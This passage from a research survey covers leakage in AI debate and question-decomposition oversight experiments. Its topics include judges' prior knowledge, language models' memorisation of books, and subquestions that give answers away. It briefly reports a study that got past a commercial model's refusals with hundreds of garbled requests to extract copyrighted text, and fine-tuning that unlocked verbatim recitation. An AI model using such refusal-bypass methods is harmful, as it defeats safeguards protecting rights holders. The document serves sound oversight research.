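| Michael and colleagues | Arguments and quotations from human debaters | Not measured; stated probabilities near 50% | 84% |
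| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Arguments and verified quotations from AI debaters | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | The same | 48% | 76% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Arguments and verified passages from AI debaters | Shown only in charts | Higher than without the text, except for Gemma 7B |

### Do current models still lack the answer?

In 2023, Michael and colleagues warned that their method might not carry over to AI judges. The Gutenberg stories are in the public domain, and GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. This was harmless when GPT-4 was a debater, since debaters are supposed to know the story, but a model judge might answer from memory. The 48% that Khan and colleagues measured a few months later suggests that the judge models of the time did not answer from memory.

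More recent results on QuALITY are less reassuring. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 39.5% of QuALITY's four-option questions correctly without the texts. Guessing would give 25%, so k is about 19%. After the researchers trained the model on a large amount of synthetic text generated from the articles, its accuracy rose to 56.2% (k of about 42%). Training on the raw articles alone did not help. This suggests that a model is most likely to remember a text that other people have summarised and discussed, and forgotten magazine stories get less of this attention than famous novels. The Google models that Eltahir and colleagues used for screening also did far better than chance without the articles.

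These figures don't apply directly to the debate experiments, because QuALITY also contains journalism, while the debates used hard questions about fiction, which models may remember less well. Khan's 48% doesn't apply to newer judges either. *Reasoners or Translators* (2026) estimates contamination on a set of tax-law questions at roughly 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for the older GPT-4.1, and its estimates are generally higher for newer leading models.

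Researchers still sometimes treat hiding the text as sufficient. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) ran debates on QuALITY stories with a model as judge, and wrote that the set-up prevents the judge from relying on background knowledge. Withholding the story from the prompt can't do that if the story was in the judge's training data. Their main comparison was between debaters rewarded for persuading the judge and debaters rewarded for helping it find the truth. Both used the same set-up, so a leak would probably distort the comparison less than the accuracy scores.

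Relying on hard topics without hiding any text is even riskier. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well. Each judge chose the statement that seemed correct, then read a debate and chose again. Before the debate, GPT-5.2 was already right 84.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 85.3%, which makes k, the share of answers known rather than guessed, about 70% for both. GPT-5.2 scored 90.4% after the debate, a gain of only 5.5 points, so judging the debate by the final score alone would greatly overstate its effect.

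Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79.0% after the debates. The correction formula would give it an accuracy of 29%, well below chance, on the questions it had not known. More plausibly, some debates led the model to abandon answers it had known, which breaks the formula's assumption that workers get known questions right. Human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their low starting score does not measure ignorance alone, because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

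False beliefs can also affect a worker's answers when a text is hidden. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which a model judge had to spot wrong answers without seeing the source material. The judge flagged 20% of correct answers as wrong when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The question probably prompted the judge to form its own answer and mark down any that disagreed. Such a judge is far from neutral even without the source, so an experimenter who checks only whether it scores near 50% could miss how strongly it favors one verdict on a particular question.

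The simplest check is still to run each judge model on the question alone, and some researchers do this routinely. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses this check to look for contaminated datasets and for questions that a weaker model can solve unaided. In either case, the judge did not need the expert.

Human judges are still easier to keep ignorant, at least of obscure stories. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged a single AI debate about a detective story they had not read, so nobody could carry anything over from an earlier debate. Giving one side a rhetorical advantage, such as jargon or extra length, moved judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The baseline was a debate without these tricks, so the study does not measure how well people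 would guess the culprit with no debate. The stories were also public puzzles, and participants earned a bonus for naming the right culprit, so some may have known or looked up the solution. If so, they would have been harder to sway, and the true effect of the rhetoric would be somewhat larger than 8.6 points.

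## What if the worker already knows the source text?

Hiding a text doesn't work if the worker has already read it. If the weighing worker in the car-crash tree recognises book X, bandwidth limits and closed pointers can't keep the ending from them. The design relies on workers' general knowledge, such as that people in debt sometimes commit fraud. Only the memory that this particular driver committed fraud is a leak.

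Ought set a stricter standard in 2018. It hoped to train machines on workers' recorded steps until the machines surpassed people, and argued that such a process could not use most of people's object-level knowledge, meaning their knowledge of the subject itself. Its example was deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. An English speaker can answer directly if the sentences are in English, but this fails for a language that none of the workers speaks. Workers would instead build up the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of its phrases, in very many small steps, using their own grasp of the language as little as possible. Ought acknowledged that finding such a decomposition would be much harder than answering the question.

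If any prior knowledge counts as leakage, almost every experiment with human workers leaks, since the workers speak the language of the text. An experimenter can accept this and still learn whether decomposition helps with problems for which people have the background, but not if the workers already know the specific item, such as the source text.

One worker who has read the source text could also affect more than one tree. To save labour, Ought proposed storing a worker's response to a workspace and reusing it whenever an identical workspace appeared. This treats workers as interchangeable, a simplification that Ought called obviously false. If a reader of book X answered the weighing node from memory, the stored answer would appear to be justified by two short summaries, and every later tree with the same summaries would reuse it.

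### Human workers who know the book

A person who has read a book can judge nearly any claim about it. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (*One Thousand and One Pairs*, 2024) had people write true and false claims about novels they had read, then asked other readers of six of the books to check 152 claims. The checkers agreed with the writers on 148.

The researchers found these people by asking which recent novels they had read. An experimenter who wants workers who don't know the text can ask the same question and exclude anyone who has read it, preferably including the title in a longer list so that the question doesn't reveal the source. Some people will still know the plot of a famous novel from a film or from conversation. Similarly, a judge in Ought's film-review experiment could have seen the film without having read Ebert's review. Using little-known texts avoids most of this problem,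 and asking workers afterwards whether they recognised anything should catch some of the remaining cases.

### What language models have memorised

A language model has memorised a text if someone could reconstruct the text from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by having a model fill in a character's name blanked out of passages from 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and contained no other character's name. The passages gave almost no clue to the character's identity, and a researcher who tried the task got every answer wrong.

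GPT-4 was right on 98% of passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter book and 57% from *1984*. It averaged 24% on classics from before 1923 and 2% on English-language novels from outside Britain and the United States. Scores were higher for books that appear often on the web. The models' wrong guesses tended to be names from books they had memorised, so a worker may also bring details from a famous novel into an unknown one. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) extends the test to other hard-to-guess words, and counts a passage as memorised only if the model restores at least two of them.

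Reciting a passage is harder than restoring a name. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) slid a 100-token window along each of 200 books. They gave 14 models the first half of each window and calculated the probability that each model would produce exactly the next 50 tokens. This is the product of 50 per-token probabilities, so a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance produces the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires about 87% per token. To check for false positives, they ran the test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold.

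The table shows how much of two novels lies within passages that each model would continue correctly at least 1% of the time. All three models had trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Averages hide differences of this size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that includes both novels, but it had memorised practically all of *1984*. An experimenter therefore has to test the particular book. Popularity is a rough guide to how much of a book a model has memorised. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) also found this in *Memorization*, when they rebuilt the whole of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens.

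Commercial models often refuse to recite copyrighted books, but may still have memorized them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four such models the opening of a book and asked for the rest word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96%, but only after the researchers got past its refusals with hundreds of garbled versions of the request. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered at most 10% of the text.

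The most worrying results for a decomposition experiment come from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), because its prompts resembled what a weighing node might receive. They described events in a book without quoting its text. The researchers trained GPT-4o and two models from other companies to expand plot summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into full text. Before this training, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 books. Given summaries of books by other authors, the trained models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books.

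That figure is generous because it pools 100 attempts per excerpt and counts any run of at least five matching words. Runs of five to nine words made up about three quarters of the recovered text. Still, coverage was far higher than before the extra training, and much higher than after training on synthetic stories. The model had evidently memorized the books before the extra training, and afterward a plot description was enough for it to reproduce text from them.

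A worker only has to remember the answer, which takes far less memory than reciting the source text. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed the documents from tests whose questions combine facts from several sources, as a root question usually does. GPT-4o still gave exactly the right answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA and 27% in MuSiQue. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, dropped 190 of its 1,604 questions because at least two of three models answered them correctly without the documents. The models could abstain when unsure, which probably reduced the number of lucky guesses.

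### A tree staffed by copies of one model

Human workers differ in what they have read, while copies of a language model have all memorized the same books. The earlier tree scores 41% when workers get each of its four subquestions right 80% of the time. Suppose that each human worker has a one-in-five chance of having read the book, and that anyone who has read it gets any node right. Workers then get each subquestion right 84% of the time, and the tree scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.84⁴, or about 60%.

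If the workers are copies of a model that knows one book in five, either all of them know a given book or none do. The score is then about 53%, the same as in the earlier case where only the root had a leak, because a root worker who knows the answer gains nothing from leaves that also know it. The affected books are also easier to find, since testing one copy on a question is enough to check every node.

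Using copies of one model does more damage when an experiment relies on several opinions. In the earlier example from Ought's film reviews, judgments of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% had a 25th percentile of 17.5%. If the person who said 40% had read the review and said 99% instead, the 25th percentile would still be 17.5%. Four copies of a model that had memorised the review would all say 99%, and the step would pass.

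Mixing models from different companies gives limited protection against leakage. Liu and colleagues found that models from three companies had memorised largely the same books, and the share of each book that could be recovered correlated at 0.90 or higher between companies. Smaller models have less prior knowledge. In *NanoKnow* (2026), supplying a relevant passage multiplied accuracy on the reading test SQuAD by 4.4 for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest, which could already answer more of the questions without it. But small models are also worse workers, so if an experimenter uses them to avoid leakage, the tree may fail for other reasons.

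### Obscure texts

The obvious choice is a text that hardly anyone has discussed, and the results for *Sandman Slim* suggest that this can work even when the model was trained on the book. *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) took this approach with QuAIL, a reading test with 15,000 questions on 800 short texts. A quarter of the texts were fiction by recent, little-known writers, and another quarter were personal stories from Quora. The researchers assumed that nobody else would have described the characters and events in these texts. The rest were news and blogs, and the researchers warned that the same information might appear elsewhere in a model's training data.

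The QuAIL dataset includes both news and fiction, and a model that answers from memory should do better on the news. *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020), a summary of the project, reports that the language model BERT scored 52.7% on news and 55.5% on fiction. But BERT had trained on Wikipedia and on a collection of free books by unpublished authors, so it may have been just as likely to know little-known fiction as news. The comparison therefore can't show whether BERT answered from memory.

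A source text also stops being obscure once the experimenters publish it. Anyone can now download QuAIL, including its questions and answers, and later models may have trained on it. Models may also have trained on a book whose text is missing from the open web. Liu and colleagues searched two huge web collections for the passages they had extracted and did not find about 61% of them, but 80 of their 81 books were in pirated libraries.

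Choosing an obscure text doesn't help if the worker can search the web for it. To measure how common each book was online, Chang and colleagues searched Google for ten-word strings from it, and strings from *A Game of Thrones* returned an average of 41 results. A worker needs only one result to find the hidden story. QuAIL's fiction came from a public website, and so did the QuALITY stories used in the debate experiments. Experimenters can block search tools for an AI worker, but a person working from home can still search in another tab.

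### Recent texts

A model can't have memorised a book that didn't exist when its training ended. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI relied on this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a decomposition experiment with AI workers. Versions of GPT-3 summarised a book in pieces, then summarised the summaries until one remained. The researchers tested this on the forty most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. People who had read the books gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven, a score that human summaries sometimes received too.

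One of the forty was Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The text was new, but most of the events it describes were not. One model's best summary covers the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, all of which GPT-3 could have learned about from older sources. Comparing the summary with the book shows that these points are correct, but not whether they came from summaries lower in the tree or from GPT-3's prior knowledge.

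If a fact in the final summary can't be traced down through the lower summaries to a passage of the book, it probably came from memory. The researchers did a similar check on BookSum, a set of books that might have been in GPT-3's training data. After inspecting the summary trees by hand, they concluded that the summaries largely reflected the structure of the books. They did not report a count, so this is an informed impression.

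Popular new books suit an experiment with AI workers, but human workers are especially likely to have read them.

Karpinska and colleagues built their benchmark, NoCha, mostly from novels published in 2023 and 2024. A model read a whole novel and had to label both a true claim and a matching false one correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 55.8%. The researchers kept most of the data private and promised to add new books, because the original novels would not stay recent. A model released in 2026 may have trained on those novels or on reviews that describe their plots.

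Repeating a study with a newer model therefore requires newer texts, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or the texts. Reusing the old texts would also make the comparison misleading, since the newer model might remember them.

New fiction can also overlap with what a model knows about the world. Six commercial models averaged 56.4% on NoCha's historical novels and 38.8% on its speculative novels, which are set in altered or invented worlds. The researchers suggest that models can use general knowledge when a story is set in the real past, though they note that the speculative novels were longer and that the claims may have differed in difficulty.

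### Invented texts

A worker can't already know a fact that the experimenter has just made up. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) hid a random five-digit number in a long irrelevant text in *∞Bench* and asked models to find it, which GPT-4 did every time. But such tasks are too simple. GPT-4 Turbo also scored 100% on a similar search task but got only 40% of NoCha's pairs right. A tree could solve the number task by giving each worker one page, much like the chapter search for the car crash.

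A realistic invented story would be a better test, but if a language model writes it, a worker that is a copy of the same model may find the plot easy to guess.

Workers can also use their memory to connect invented facts to real ones. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) planted invented facts about authors in long texts, then asked about each author by naming only a book. For example, the text might give a writer's favourite thing, and the question would ask for the favourite thing of whoever wrote a certain novel. Llama 3.1 70B recalled who wrote the book and answered 96% of these questions correctly, or 72% when the researchers added three random facts. They were testing whether models could combine the two kinds of knowledge. In a decomposition experiment, the same ability could hide a broken tree, because a worker would fill in a step that no other node had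 passed on.

### Altered texts

Changing an existing text takes less work than writing a new one. The novels in ∞Bench came from study-guide websites, so models had probably been trained on them, and Zhang and colleagues replaced the main characters' names and other prominent details. When Karpinska and colleagues showed excerpts of the altered novels to GPT-4 Turbo, it recognised the originals and identified the changes. This fits with the finding that a plot summary can be enough to prompt recall. New names would hide the source from a worker that knows only the names, but may not hide it from one that knows the plot.

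Changing the answer itself offers more protection. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer wherever it appeared in a passage, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share for which it still gave the original answer and p_s the share for which it gave the new one, the memorisation ratio is

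M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

A model that gave the old answer 30% of the time and the new one 50% of the time would have a ratio of 37.5%, because the ratio leaves out the 20% of answers that match neither. The ratio rose with model size. One model returned the original answer up to 20% of the time and another up to 75%. Much of this memory came from the questions the researchers had trained the models on, so the figures don't apply to a worker that has only read the book. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that 2–15% of answers still came from memory when the researchers had altered every supporting document.

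If the source text is altered so that the correct answer changes, workers who remember the original lower a decomposition experiment's score instead of raising it. Suppose a fifth of root workers remember the original ending of book X and trust it over the subanswers. A tree that would otherwise score 41% then scores 33%. This score understates how well decomposition works, but a good score can't be due to memory of the original.

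The alterations have to be consistent. If the driver now crashes out of jealousy, somebody must change chapter 9, the crash scene and every later reference to either. Even replacing a single answer in a short passage can cause problems. When Longpre and colleagues swapped in another answer of the same type, human graders found 84% of the passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and could identify the intended answer in 82%, compared with 91%.

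Fang and colleagues rewrote facts more selectively. They flagged questions that a model seemed to answer from memory, found the passage supporting each answer, wrote several contradictory versions, and kept the one that conflicted most with the model's prior knowledge. One rewrite changed the answer from Dubai to Mars. Scores fell on all four tests, by as much as 30% for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA. They attribute the drop to models losing the benefit of memory, but the method also selects for implausible text, which might lower the scores of a model with no memory of the answer. Replacing answers at random lowered scores by less, which fits either explanation.

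Workers also seem to rely more on prior knowledge when they see more text. Fu and colleagues gave two small models texts that contradicted their prior knowledge, surrounded by varying amounts of irrelevant material. The models relied on memory more often as the text got longer. Cooper and colleagues found that models reproduced more memorised passages when given longer openings, up to a point. These results suggest that a node with one page will rely on prior knowledge less than a lone worker with the whole book. If so, prior knowledge could help the lone worker more than the tree and make decomposition look worse than it is.

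### Telling the worker to ignore what it knows

Many experimenters instruct the model to use only the supplied text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the full text of 25 classics, without title or author, and told them not to use previous knowledge of the book. The models also summarised each book from memory, given only its title and author. Language models then judged which summary was more complete.

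The summaries based on the text usually beat those written from memory. But Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* from memory beat most or all of its summaries based on the text, partly because some of the latter were incomplete. A root worker with that much knowledge could answer many questions about these books without a tree. The experiment doesn't show whether the instruction worked, since every summary based on the text was written with that instruction.

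Instructions to ignore prior knowledge are usually hard to check. The text and the model's memory tend to agree, so a right answer looks the same whether or not the model obeyed. Texts that contradict the model's memory can expose the difference, but the evidence from them is mixed. *Harnessing the Unseen* cites one study that used prompts to make models disregard what they knew, and another in which models shown conflicting evidence answered from memory instead. Such an instruction may also discourage a model from mentioning that it recognises the book, and the experimenter would then lose a useful warning.

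A more drastic option is to build a worker that knows very little. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text. On SQuAD without the paragraphs, a 3-billion-parameter model of this kind answered 1.9% of questions correctly, compared with 39.7% for one trained on ordinary text. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, the scores were 3.8% and 40.3%. These models are very small by current standards, and the method also removes general facts that a weighing worker needs.

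## How can the wording of a subquestion give the answer away?

Even a worker who remembers nothing of a text can learn about it from a question, but only if whoever wrote the question knew something about the text. Suppose the root worker in the car-crash tree has not read book X, has received no answers yet, and asks the chapter 9 node, "Does this chapter show that he needed the insurance money?" The question sounds informed, but the insurance money is a guess. The worker would have been just as likely to ask about it if the driver had fallen asleep at the wheel, so the question doesn't reveal what happened in the book.

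A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this exact. Let T be the hidden text, K everything about the text that has reached the writer, and Q the subquestion. If Q depends on T only through K, then

I(T; Q) ≤ I(T; K).

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, or the reverse. A writer can lose information about the text while phrasing a question but can't add any. Suppose a crash is equally likely to be fraud or an accident, and the writer's only information is a summary that points to the right answer 80% of the time. The summary then has about 0.28 bits of mutual information with the answer, out of the one bit needed to determine it, and nobody who relies on the wording alone can be right more than 80% of the time. If the writer has no information about the text, the wording is not evidence for either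 answer, however leading it is.

K includes whatever the writer remembers from before the experiment. It also includes the root question, which already reveals that a car crashed.

The inequality limits how much information gets through, but it doesn't keep that information where the design wants it. Suppose a motive node has reported the call about the insurance policy, and the root worker then asks the scene node, "Does he crash on purpose, for the insurance?" The scene worker was supposed to judge one page on its own. If they say yes because of the question, the root worker counts the same clue twice. The question has leaked information into the scene node, even though that information came from inside the tree. A leading question from a writer who doesn't know the answer can also push a worker towards a wrong answer, but that is bias rather than a leak.

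### Writers who have seen everything

Leaks from outside the tree can inflate its score. They come from subquestion writers who know more than the tree has found out: experts, oracles, experimenters, and AI models that read or solve the whole problem before splitting it.

In 2019 Ought built a system on the language model GPT-2 that split questions into subquestions, searched Google for each, and combined the answers. One of its test questions asked what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. A decomposer that knows only the question has to ask first who played Martha Alston. One that remembers who played her could instead ask "What role does Ellen DeGeneres play in *Finding Nemo*?", which gives away the answer to that first subquestion.

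*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much a fully informed writer can pass on. Three stronger models wrote out their reasoning on a problem, and four weaker models had to answer the same problem after reading growing portions of that reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the weaker models scored 16% to 46% alone and almost matched the stronger ones when given the complete reasoning. When they had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the right number had appeared in the text, so they were copying it.

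But deleting the final answer would not have been enough. When the weaker models could continue reasoning from the partial text, 88% of their first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the text. On logic puzzles with multi-part answers, models that could continue reasoning had seen an average of 38% of the parts when they first got the whole puzzle right.

These texts were far longer than a subquestion, so a subquestion will usually pass on less information. But a model that has solved the problem before decomposing it can reveal much of the solution in its subquestions, even if it leaves out the answer. One check is to give a weak worker the subquestions without any answers and see whether it can answer the root question more easily.

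### The ice ship, question by question

The demonstration in Ought's 2019 talk, about the ship of ice and wood pulp, is short enough to check in full.

The root question is "According to the Wikipedia article, could Project Habakkuk have worked?", and the two candidate answers blame either fundamental problems with the approach or the opposition of military commanders. The judge can infer from "could have worked" that nobody built the ship, which fits both answers. The project's name is more of a risk, because a judge who has heard of it needs no experts. (According to the article, the project's board concluded in December 1943 that the ship was impractical, because of the resources and technical difficulties involved.)

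The judge then asks for the best argument that the second answer is better than the first. The second answer must be the one about the commanders, since the argument that comes back is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that a boat can be made of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. Because the question singles out one answer, someone who receives it may suppose that the asker favours that answer. But the asker has not read the article, so the preference would not be evidence that the answer is right. The judge should still ask for the best argument for the first answer, so that both answers get a defence.

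The next subquestion, "How strong is that argument?", doesn't favour either answer, but a new judge also needs to see the argument. If the argument contains a word like "proved", the judge receives an expert's verdict along with the evidence.

One reply is that certain claims refute the argument. The judge asks whether a given claim, if true, would refute it. This question is well built because it takes only logic to answer, and "if true" means the judge doesn't have to guess about the article.

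A judge could answer yes to the last question, "Is it true that they didn't think it would work at scale?", without looking at any quotation. People seldom ask whether somebody *didn't* think something unless they have a reason, and here the idea came from an expert who had read the article. A careful judge would remember that the malicious expert can invent claims too. But the judge can also tell from the wording what to look for. One expert offers a quotation about pykrete being bulletproof and the other offers one doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier from it, so the judge only has to match the words to the question.

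"What did the presenters conclude from their test?" would be too neutral, because the article reports both conclusions and both quotations would be accurate replies. A better question is "Did the presenters think a full-size ship would work, think it would not, or give no view?" It still reveals that size matters, which the judge has to know, but it gives no reason to prefer one option.

### Oracles

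Unlike an expert in this game, the oracles that Ought introduced in late 2018 had no opponent. Ought added them to save time, after seven one-hour sessions in which participants finished only a few problems, mostly reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

An oracle's answer replaces the one a whole subtree would have produced, and the two may differ even when both are true. For example, a worker who has read only chapter 9 might answer its motive node by reporting that the driver is in debt, has quarrelled with his brother, has been drinking, and has asked what his policy pays. An oracle who knows how the book ends may report only that he asked about the policy. That answer is true and relevant, but by leaving out the other motives, the oracle makes the choice that the weighing worker was supposed to make.

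The choice of which questions oracles answer also reveals information. If participants know that oracles take the routine questions, they can tell that the difficulty lies in the remaining ones.

Ought's example of an oracle's job is a question that decomposition could clearly handle, which suggests the remedy. An oracle that must reply with a chapter number or a yes or no has little room to bring in global context. For open questions, someone who has read only the relevant chapter and doesn't know the root question can answer almost as quickly. This saves less time overall, because one oracle can no longer serve the whole tree.

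In 2019 Ought described how oracles led it towards factored evaluation. If expert oracles summarise whole subtrees, and adversaries choose which subtrees to expand in order to show that decomposition fails, the result is close to a game between an honest and a malicious expert. The adversaries also help against leaks, because they have a motive to challenge an oracle's slanted summary.

### Questions that contain a proposed answer

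Many subquestions in factored evaluation have to quote an answer because the task is to judge it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing an AI model's answer affects people who know the model is usually right.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%, and the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. On average, their odds on that answer grew about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot errors but still became more confident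 in the model's wrong answers.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions. They read GPT-4's answer, again right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about twenty minutes. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, as those who received it scored 73% and the others scored 74%.

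The writer of the subquestions in those lists had already seen an answer, and the wording shows it. One item in the published example is a neutral request for the exact translation of a Lojban word. But according to the note beside it, the answer will help to show whether option B "incorrectly translates" the English verb, while the matching note for option A has "correctly". A reader who knows no Lojban can tell which option the writer prefers. The wording made no difference in this study, because the participants had already read GPT-4's answer. In a decomposition tree, it would carry the answer into nodes that were not supposed to have it.

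If a subquestion quotes an answer from a usually reliable source, a worker's agreement is weak confirmation. Five workers who have all read "the contract is void" may all agree that it is, and the root worker will mistake one opinion for five independent checks. Recchia and colleagues add that evaluators who guess what a model would say may be biased in the same way, so deleting the quotation doesn't help if the rest of the question makes the quoted answer obvious.

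The study doesn't show how large the effect would be in a decomposition experiment. Its participants knew that the model was usually right, whereas Ought's judges knew that one of their two experts was lying and had less reason to defer. It also had no randomly assigned group that researched the questions without seeing an answer. A separate group of ten people who did this scored 73%, about the same as everyone else.

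### Stating the answer or helping the reader

An experimenter can't ban informative wording, because a good subquestion has to inform the worker about the task. Researchers who study AI explanations have a similar problem. They judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer, and an explanation that just repeats the answer passes this test easily. Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed a correction, LAS, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020).

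The observer, itself a language model, predicts the answer three times: from the original input, from the input and the explanation, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The researchers work out how much the explanation improves accuracy within the leaking group and within the non-leaking group, then average the two gains:

LAS = ½ (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group).

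The groups count equally whatever their size, so a writer can't score well just by leaking often.

For subquestions, the worker's window corresponds to the input and the wording to the explanation. Suppose two writers each phrase the same 100 subquestions, and workers answer both writers' versions and a neutral version of each.

| Writer | Can a reader answer from the wording alone? | Questions | Right with neutral wording | Right with the writer's wording | Gain |
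|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80 | 48 | 80 | +40 points |
| A | No | 20 | 10 | 8 | −10 points |
| B | Yes | 50 | 30 | 45 | +30 points |
| B | No | 50 | 28 | 43 | +30 points |

Both writers raise the workers' accuracy from 58% to 88%. But writer A's leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is 15 and writer B's is 30, because A's subquestions help only when they contain the answer.

The real results have the same pattern. On a set of commonsense questions, the observer reached 92.3% accuracy with one model's explanations and 90.1% with human explanations, but the model's explanations had an LAS score of −1.3 and the human ones scored 14.7. By this measure, about 85% of the human explanations for that set leaked, as did about 97% of the human explanations for another set, so a leak doesn't make an explanation bad.

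When there are only two possible answers, a lucky guess puts a harmless wording in the leaking group half the time, and the other group fills up with wordings that point to the wrong answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that LAS also fails when everything leaks, because one of the groups is then empty. On a set of true-or-false questions, they found that LAS gave a score of 0.131 to sentences that only restated the question with its answer, and 0.024 to facts that people had collected to support the answer.

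*REV* (2022) tried to measure only the new information that an explanation adds beyond a restatement. Jiang and colleagues object that the restatement usually gives the answer away, which leaves almost nothing to measure. Their method trains a small model to guess the answer from the explanation alone, finds the words it relies on, and rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The evaluator is then trained on all the versions so that it learns to ignore those words. The supporting facts scored 0.115 alone and 0.119 with a sentence stating the answer, while the empty restatement scored 0.043.

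Recent work mostly changes the test instead. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), the observer has to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question, so repeating the old answer may not help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares the observer's predictions with and without the explanation, and shows the model's original answer in both cases so that only what the explanation adds can count. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the gain as a share of the possible gain, the same calculation used to correct for prior knowledge. For one small model, explanations raised the observer's accuracy from 66.2% to 71.5%, or 16% of the possible improvement.

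Replacing names with neutral labels protects against leakage less than it seems to. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied observers that predict how a model classifies texts, with class names such as "surgeon" replaced by labels such as Class_1. A sham explanation that only named the class behind each label beat every real explanation method. They recommend always including such a sham. In a decomposition experiment, that would mean running some nodes with a question that openly states the answer. If the ordinary questions score nearly as well, they are probably leaking.

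None of these measures is strict enough for a tree. The question "What does the driver do with his seat belt before the crash?" doesn't state why he crashed, and a reader who saw only the question could not be sure, so LAS would credit it with helping the worker to reason. But a writer who has read the page already knows that the seat belt matters, and has done the worker's searching for them. Writer B's 30 points may also be a leak, depending on what B had read.

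### Which safeguards work?

Fixed templates are the easiest protection. In the film-review experiment, Ought used the same sentence for true and false claims, asking every judge of a quotation step how likely the claim was to be true given the quotations. But the claim inserted into the template could still leak information, because the expert who wrote it had read the review. One-sided templates may also encourage agreement. Most steps got an average estimate above 50%, even those with claims that the experts considered false. This kind of bias makes judges worse at telling true claims from false ones, but it doesn't reveal the answer to them.

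By the data processing inequality, a rewriter who has not read the source can't add information about it to the question. But they may not recognise which clues to remove. Someone who has never heard of pykrete, for example, has no reason to think that "at scale" is a clue. A safer method is to have blind writers compose the question from scratch, given only the parent's purpose, and then ask the parent whether it will do.

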